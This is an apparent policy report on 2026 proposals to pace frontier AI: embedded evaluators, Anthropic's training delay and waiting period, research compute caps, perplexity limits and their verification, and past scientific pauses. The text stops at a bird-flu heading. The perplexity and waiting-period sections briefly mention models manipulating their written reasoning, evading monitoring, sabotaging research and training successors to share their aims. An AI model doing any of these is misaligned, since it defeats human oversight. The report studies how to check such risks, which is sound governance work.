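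*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as a success and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Supporters of light regulation also approved of the voluntary approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (October 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" by the White House and leading companies as a step towards self-regulation, but noted that other questions remained open.

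### Embedded evaluators after September

The accord included only part of Amodei's first step. Its third layer requires a company to have an outside auditor or evaluator, but an auditor who visited once a year would seem to qualify. The embedded evaluators Huamani and Chan describe would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, already had experience inside the companies. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic said it would work with METR to review its own incidents. But these were separate reviews with start and end dates, like METR's studies of the whole industry, and such reviews are poorly suited to catching a secret training run.

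Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts that even permanent evaluators would work without government backing. Amodei had pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expected voluntary evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

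Pay is part of the problem. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for $80,000 would probably soon apply for a job there, and might hesitate to criticize a future employer. Matching Anthropic's salaries would take a lot of money, which Karpf expects would come from people invested in the company. METR avoids that conflict of interest by refusing payment for its assessments, but this doesn't close the pay gap.

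Karpf also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". This is a serious weakness, but evaluators still have some use, because if a company threw them out, rivals would learn of it quickly and could stop waiting. The threat of that response weakens near the end of a race, as any threat of retaliation does.

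### Self-policing and regulatory capture

Karpf's broader complaint, that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, is only partly fair. The essay calls on governments to require embedded evaluators, and in June Amodei had said that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Karpf is more convincing when he says that Amodei wants to make Anthropic's existing practices compulsory, which would burden its rivals more than Anthropic.

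On the night of September 12, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they didn't, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, their appeals would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an industry shaping the rules for its own benefit) or else "an election-season psyop".

The challenge is a poor test of sincerity, because race pressure can keep a company from slowing down alone even if it wants everyone to wait. If the two companies agreed to slow down together, they might violate competition law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) are also suspicious of this legal obstacle and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

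But Sacks was right that the companies could do some things without a new law. Altman conceded this when he said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation, and Amodei did when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic had argued for regulation for years even though doing so attracted that accusation. But a company that stood to gain from the rules would also have kept arguing for them.

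Lobbying is a better test of sincerity than essays or dares, because a company that wants its rivals held back should also support rules that bind itself. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to work against what they say in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI's defenders can cite its support for some bills in Congress, which Lehane listed at the Washington briefing, and its work on a policy for reporting serious incidents before any law required one. If Bores is right, OpenAI was promising access to outside evaluators while opposing laws that would have required it to keep providing that access.

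## Anthropic's training delay and its waiting period before internal use

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

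Anthropic sets the standard for starting the run and judges whether it has met that standard. As with the pauses that summer, Anthropic announced the delay only after the delay had begun.

During the delay, customers kept the models they already had (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and Anthropic continued its research into better ones with fewer people. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reported that dozens of technical staff had already moved from the main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. In September, Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that companies should use the time from a slowdown to build "serious preventative controls", and Anthropic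 seems to have been doing some of that.

The second measure is a *waiting period*. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on building more capable models, though staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, so Anthropic could drop it without breaking a promise.

Amodei proposes that the law require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. AI can't yet do this, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his comparison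 of the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

### Delaying one run and delaying every model

Suppose a company finishes a better model every 60 days and must wait 60 days before using each one for research. Its researchers will always be one model behind. If the company finishes Model 2 on day 0, they have to keep using Model 1 until day 60. They can then switch to Model 2, but by then the company has finished Model 3, which they can't use until day 120.

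How far the wait sets the company back depends on how much each new model would have helped. Suppose each model makes research 20% faster than the last, and each successor takes 20% more work, so that without a wait the company would finish a new model every 60 days. During a 60-day wait, the researchers use the older model and do what would have taken 50 days with the newer one. They then need another 10 days with the newer model to finish. Each generation therefore takes 70 days instead of 60, and after six generations the company is 60 days behind schedule.

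For the same company, a 14-day wait adds a little over two days to each generation, or 14 days after six generations. With a 90-day wait, the researchers would be two models behind for part of each cycle, and a generation would take about 75 days. The wait adds more time when AI is improving itself quickly. If each model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would add 30 days to each generation instead of 10.

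Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days (6 × 14), which he finds pitifully small. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during each wait. He calls both assumptions optimistic. The example above gives a delay of only 14 days over the same six generations because it assumes research continues at five-sixths of full speed during each wait.

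A delay to one pretraining run sets the company back only once. If Anthropic's next model arrives 42 days late and would have made research 20% faster, its researchers lose about a week of progress. They may lose less if they can improve the existing models with further training in the meantime. They can also keep refining their methods, so the delayed run may produce a better model than it would have in November. Customers, however, still have to wait the full six weeks to buy the model.

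### How the AI Futures Project estimates a delay

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how quickly AI could automate AI research. The model's main quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used for an AI with improvements in the methods that use it. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

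The forecasters first estimate how much effective compute is needed to build an "Automated Coder", which they define as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They originally based the estimate on METR's measurements of how long a programming task models can complete. But nobody knew what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any would.

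Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They prefer the uplift method, in which they estimate how long the extra speed takes to double, then extend the trend to the level of an Automated Coder. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5, so one doubling makes them twice as fast and a second makes them three times as fast.

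For the waiting period, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports delays to two later milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

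| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

All of these figures are for a wait that stays in force until the milestone arrives. Each day of waiting delays the full automation of AI research by roughly one day, and the later milestones by about two. The later milestones are probably delayed more because they are more model generations away, and because each new model matters more to research once AI does most of it.

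By contrast, Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. His estimate covers only the pretraining delay, not any effect of moving staff out of capabilities research.

Lifland stresses that the figures for the 60 to 90 day wait are highly uncertain medians from wide ranges. Each delay is the difference between a forecast with the measure and one without it, so an error in the overall timetable may largely cancel out. An error in the estimate of how much research speeds up as models improve would not cancel out. Gould and Bostock's results don't provide an independent check on that estimate, because they come from the same forecasting model.

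Lifland also generously assumes that the proposed law's wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law within weeks, and Amodei's version covers only significant improvements. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements instead. Suppose "significantly greater" means 10% better, and each new version is 4% better than the last. If the rule compares each version with the one before, none ever has to wait. If it compares each with the last version that completed a wait, the third new version has to wait, because three 4% improvements compound to about 12.5%.

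Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei had wanted for alignment work, because researchers could keep working with an only slightly worse model. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who also wants the government to block models whose safeguards haven't kept pace with their capabilities. But the wait is the part with a specified length, and that length looks too short. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power would add about a year.

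A much longer wait would have a larger effect. The AI Futures Project has raised the idea of a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research. In the example above, the researchers would at first be four or five generations behind, and would work at less than half the speed they could otherwise reach. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls rules of this kind "deployment lags" and also considers a "freeze", which bars models above a chosen capability level from AI research.

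### Checking a wait that customers can't see

A company could sell a new model on the first day of its waiting period, so outsiders cannot use the release date to check whether the company is keeping its promise. They need to know which model its researchers are using and what they are using it for.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to fix the starting date. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, a saved copy of a model during or after training. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and as many as 90 later. The rule would apply once a checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, which closes the loophole of many small steps. In an emergency, the auditor could release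 one checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

The proposal lets the developer continue training a checkpoint while it waits. Blocking further training too would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and would risk the jump in capabilities that can follow a pause in large training runs.

Once the auditor has the fingerprint, computer records could show how the company uses the model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log which model handled each internal task and which research jobs that model started. An auditor could then check whether a new model was doing capabilities research during its waiting period. Some work would still be hard to judge because it serves both safety and capabilities. For example, an engineer might use the new model to fix a fault in a monitoring system, and the same fix might make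 training runs more reliable.

Amodei says Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. They would be well placed to check the 14-day wait, and they could also answer a question from the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). One reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a trick. That is plausible if Anthropic is lying outright, but less so if the delay merely suits its schedule.

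### When only one company waits

No rival seems to have matched either measure in the days after the announcement. On December 1, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would slow down. OpenAI was promoting a different idea, that developers agree on common limits on a measure of how well their models predict text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss this idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

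A delay by one company can postpone the arrival of a dangerous capability by no more than that company's lead over its nearest rival. Suppose keeping to the 14-day wait makes Anthropic reach some capability 28 days later than it otherwise would. If Anthropic was 10 days ahead, the rival gets there first, and the capability arrives only 10 days later. If Anthropic was 60 days ahead, the capability arrives the full 28 days later, and Anthropic is still first. If the two were level, the delay doesn't postpone the capability's arrival.

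Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales from its next model while barely slowing its research. Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although one morning's trading is weak evidence about what the delay will cost.

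The gain could be larger if trailing companies depend on the leader. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Anthropic's better security should help prevent theft, but the 14-day wait does not stop a competitor from training on the answers of a model already on sale. Anthropic's separate hold on general releases would do more to prevent that.

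Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors are guaranteed to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. He favors a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which relies on the shock of one company stopping as well as the time gained.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic using hypothetical odds. He supposed that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points, unless it changed what the others did. For stopping to be worthwhile, the shock of Anthropic's exit would have to raise the 60% chance to more than 80%.

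That bet is about leaving the race, and a longer wait would be less risky for Anthropic than leaving. If it leads by 60 days, it could adopt a wait that sets it back 30 days and still be ahead. The size of its lead matters more to that choice than a guarantee from every competitor. Anthropic may not know how large its lead is, because its rivals also have unreleased models.

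## Proposals to limit research computing or capability

Two proposals from November 2026 would limit research computing or model capability, whereas a waiting period limits which models a company's researchers may use. The AI Futures Project proposes a *research compute cap*, a ceiling on the share of a company's computing power spent on making models more capable. OpenAI proposes that companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only as safety methods improve.

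### Moving computing power out of research

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses about two-thirds of its computing power to make models more capable. It publishes this figure, and an independent auditor checks it. Under a ceiling, the company then moves most of that power to serving customers and to safety work.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
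| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% | About 1% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts towards the cap because it helps improve the next model. The total for capabilities therefore falls from 66% to 20%.

A cap should cost a company less than a pause, because the company can sell the computing power its researchers give up. In the example, it ends up with about two and a half times as much computing power for customers. But the extra capacity is worth little if customers leave for a rival whose models have kept improving, so a company would still want its main rivals to sign.

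Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. This is the very rapid progress that could follow once AI does most AI research. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait causes a delay of two to five months, depending on the milestone. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

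The cap limits research to a share of a company's total computing power, so the amount allowed grows as the total grows. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research computing by a factor of 4.4, but a company that doubles its total every year would return to its original amount of research computing in a little over two years. A lasting agreement would have to lower the percentage as companies build data centers, or cap the amount instead.

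### Counting and sorting the work

To apply the cap, an auditor needs to know how much computing power a company has and how all of it is used. Under the plan on Larsen and Dean's website, the company logs every job, including its chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran it. For research jobs, it also logs the code and data. The company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, because a new chip does more in an hour than an old one. It also estimates how much computing power sat idle, for example in spare machines.

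AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. That covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training better models, and running models internally to help with any of this. They admit the line is hard to draw exactly, but don't think this matters much as long as no internal work outside the cap can improve capabilities a lot.

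Counting mixed work as capabilities research closes a loophole, but it makes some of the most valuable safety work compete for scarce computing power. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to general AI progress. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and was key to the first AI assistants. It would have counted against the cap under these rules. A company could still do such work within its 15%, but only by giving up other research that might earn it more money.

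In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that the government set minimum shares of computing for uses other than capabilities research, perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety, and require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its rivals. But publication could also spread a dangerous advance to developers outside the agreement. The plan allows limited exceptions, which would probably have to cover such cases.

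Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish their figures every two weeks. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If mislabeled projects used 5% of that category's computing power, a sample of 30 would include at least one about 79% of the time. This exceeds the two-thirds of breaches that checkers must catch in the two-company game, but someone would still have to recognize that the project was mislabeled.

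Misreporting is the main weakness. Larsen and Dean consider their basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If this means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it promised. The cap would be weaker but still effective, since 21% is far below 66%. They also want companies to report the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety framework that California requires and later moving to financial disclosures.

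### Caps compared with waiting periods

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that enforcing a waiting period requires much the same accounts as enforcing a cap. Besides checking which model each internal job uses, an auditor has to tell internal work from customer work and make sure that no computing power is missing from the books. A waiting period does require less sorting, because the auditor only has to judge jobs that use a model still in its wait, rather than all of the company's research.

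Lifland prefers the cap to other limits on what goes into research. He wants to slow the search for better methods as well as the training runs that use them. Otherwise, capabilities may jump when training restarts, and China could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

Under both caps and waiting periods, progress could also jump if the agreement ended or a company broke it. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company under a cap could move its computing power back to research, while a company in a waiting period already has a better model that it isn't using. The spare computing power is probably less dangerous than the unused model, because a thief can copy a model but can't easily take a data center.

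The nine-month waiting period that Lifland and colleagues favor has a safety benefit that a cap lacks, because it would delay when AI could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own aims. A cap lets the newest model do research from its first day, though with less computing power. Lifland and colleagues still recommend choosing either the waiting period or the minimum shares, not both.

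### Making progress conditional on proof of safety

Computing power and the age of a model are only rough guides to risk, and Lifland and colleagues think the ideal system would regulate risk directly. A company could keep improving its models as long as independent assessors agreed that the risk stayed below a ceiling. Their example of a ceiling is a 1% chance per month of existential catastrophe, which roughly means human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future.

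Such a rule would reward companies for being careful rather than merely slow. Companies would have a reason to agree on training methods that were ten times less efficient but safer, because each would lower its own risk score by adopting them. A company with a strong safety case could move ahead and use its better models for safety research. Pachocki took a similar position in *An Alien Mind*. He wanted companies' own safety frameworks to become widely mandated requirements for further development, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

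Nobody can measure this kind of risk well. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop partly because it couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and telling a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one would be much harder. Lifland and colleagues accept that the judgments would be subjective, which leaves more room for government incompetence or malice. They also accept that the system would take longer to prepare. Larsen and colleagues think a promise to write a convincing safety case is easier to game than a numerical limit.

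Even a ceiling that sounds strict can allow a lot of danger. Under a ceiling of 1% a month, one company's risk of causing a catastrophe could reach about 11% over a year. If five companies each stayed just below the ceiling, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be about 45%.

Competition would also put pressure on the assessors, because a company that failed would have to wait while rivals that passed continued, and so would have a strong reason to dispute the result. The system would still need the same records of computing use as a cap. Lifland notes that if a company must stop training until it has the required safeguards, somebody has to check that none of its data centers is still training.

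### OpenAI's limits on capability

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for common limits on a measure called perplexity, along with other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki also wants companies to agree on ways to test models and to check each other's safety claims, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

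Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the broader idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki had warned in September that OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning was becoming less dependable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also makes them much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

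*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI argues that careful companies would lose ground unless their rivals followed the same rules. By its own account, it halted both training runs and tests of its strongest models that September, "at a real competitive cost". But if a limit has no number, no one to check it and no penalty, a company has little reason to expect its rivals to wait.

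### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts three word fragments in a row and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, which is a kind of average, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely fragments. A better model that gave each correct fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

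Researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. They measure it after pretraining, before a model learns from rewards, using text kept out of the training data.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's internal code fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which they began solving open mathematical problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next new abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks AI could be contributing to breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

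A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute because it also accounts for improvements in training methods. A company that learns to train the same model with half the compute could then train a better model under a compute limit, but not under a perplexity limit. The research compute cap instead slows the research that finds such methods.

However, companies can't tell from a perplexity score what a model can do. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Companies would therefore have to choose a limit without knowing which dangers lay just beyond it. Pachocki acknowledged this problem, and also that companies are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture progress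 after pretraining.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, companies can manipulate it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

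The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's evidence, which compares loss with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

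Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on pretraining set just above GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the company's progress in that period. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws were relying on pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would slow progress more now than it would have in 2024.

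In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights to estimate how much progress could continue under such a limit. He found that models with the same perplexity still gained 6.9 points a year on a general capability index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. This is 52% as fast, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. He concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' models. The effect could be smaller because companies would move researchers and computing power to work the cap didn't restrict. It could also be larger if later training eventually stops producing improvements without a better pretrained model.

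Companies could also manipulate perplexity, because a few very bad guesses can raise it sharply. If the first model in the example gave its last fragment a probability of 1/1000 instead of 1/8, its perplexity would jump from 4 to 20. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity and so comply with any limit, but could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data, and perhaps training the model a little more to see whether hidden abilities appeared. If a company has a legitimate reason to train its models differently, it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

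Kaplan's third and most serious objection is that a company that couldn't improve pretraining would put more into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's September essay lends this some support. He wrote that a model that seems well aligned can learn to bend its reasoning to reach a goal if it is trained enough on very hard objectives. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

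But Pachocki also argues in the essay that abilities a model gains by learning to reason in writing are easier to monitor than those it has without writing anything down, and that better pretraining increases the second kind. A perplexity limit might therefore keep models easier to monitor while making their training riskier. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well companies can ensure, under heavier training, that the written reasoning still reflects how a model reaches its answers.

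*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Anthropic's objection that companies could also use the time under a limit to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues share this worry and would restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would delay progress and companies could improve the standard later. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

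### Which limit rivals could check

Companies can't yet check whether others are keeping to either limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves, according to Kaplan. A shared test would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make one fairly easily. Ivanov's results support them. After correcting for differences in how models divide text into fragments, he got similar results on web pages, code and other text.

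If companies used a shared test, a limit on perplexity would be easier to check than a cap on research computing. An auditor could run the test on each pretrained model that a company handed over, then inspect how the company had trained it. To check a cap, the auditor would need to track all of the company's computing power continuously and make thousands of judgments about what the work was for. Evaluators embedded in the company would be better suited to this than occasional visitors. The advantage of a perplexity limit is smaller if a company might hide a model, because the auditor would then have to account for all of the company's computing power anyway.

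A perplexity limit is easy to check, but a company could comply without slowing down, for example by doubling its spending on reinforcement learning. A cap on computing covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and the research behind them. A perplexity limit also reveals more about who is ahead than a cap does, unless an auditor reports only whether companies comply. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, companies usually take more risks when they know each other's strength.

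The condition for raising the limit is the hardest part of OpenAI's proposal to check. A shared test could show that no company had gone below a loss of 0.70, but no comparable number exists for how well people understand and monitor a model. Companies could agree that everyone had kept to the limit and still disagree about whether it was time to raise it.

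## Earlier voluntary pauses: gene splicing, bird flu and Covid-19 vaccines

Scientists and companies outside AI have also promised to wait, and some had the same trouble deciding when to stop waiting. Biologists paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and some of their bird flu experiments in 2012, and nine Covid-19 vaccine makers promised in 2020 not to seek approval too early.

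| Pause | Who promised | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing (July 1974) | 11 scientists, who asked all others to join | After an attempt to evaluate the hazards | A conference partly lifted it after seven months, and detailed rules followed in July 1976 |
| Bird flu (January 2012) | 39 researchers | After 60 days | It lasted a year |
| Covid-19 vaccines (September 2020) | Nine chief executives | For each vaccine, once a late-stage trial showed it was safe and effective | The first makers applied in November 2020 |

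### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with DNA that included genes from a tumor virus, and a colleague worried that it could get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory staff. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. But by the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* new genes for antibiotic resistance.

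A year later, Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others published a letter in the journal *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that those strains didn't already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or viruses.

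The pause was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The letter set no end date or test for deciding when that point had been reached. Its signatories admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

Nobody could punish a scientist who ignored the letter. Many protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the pause. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in California. The meeting ran from February 24 to 27, 1975, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). The scientists decided, though not unanimously, to restart the work under strict rules. One principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, according to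 *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers, and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels also required stricter safeguards as the danger increased. Weakened bacteria made an escape much less serious, but frontier AI developers have no equivalent.

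Federal lawmakers proposed legal controls, but none became law. NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines, and it relaxed them within a few years as experience showed the dangers were minimal. Berg later thought the early caution might have helped the technology succeed. It also made scientists less open. After the controversy, they tended not to share ideas for future research in public, according to *Tinkering with genes and embryos*, a history of the first genetically modified mice.

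The experiments turned out to be fairly safe, so this pause is poor evidence that waiting prevents disasters. It is better evidence that a whole field can stop when its leaders ask. But stopping was easier for these biologists than it would be for AI companies. Although *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces arguments about public health and commercialization back to the prospect of cloning genes, there was little money at stake in 1974, and nobody was losing customers by waiting. Boyer didn't co-found Genentech, the first big gene-splicing company, until 1976.

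Scientists also had less reason to cheat than AI companies would. A scientist gets credit for an experiment by publishing it, which would have revealed the breach, whereas an AI company can profit from a secret model by using it for its own research.

### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

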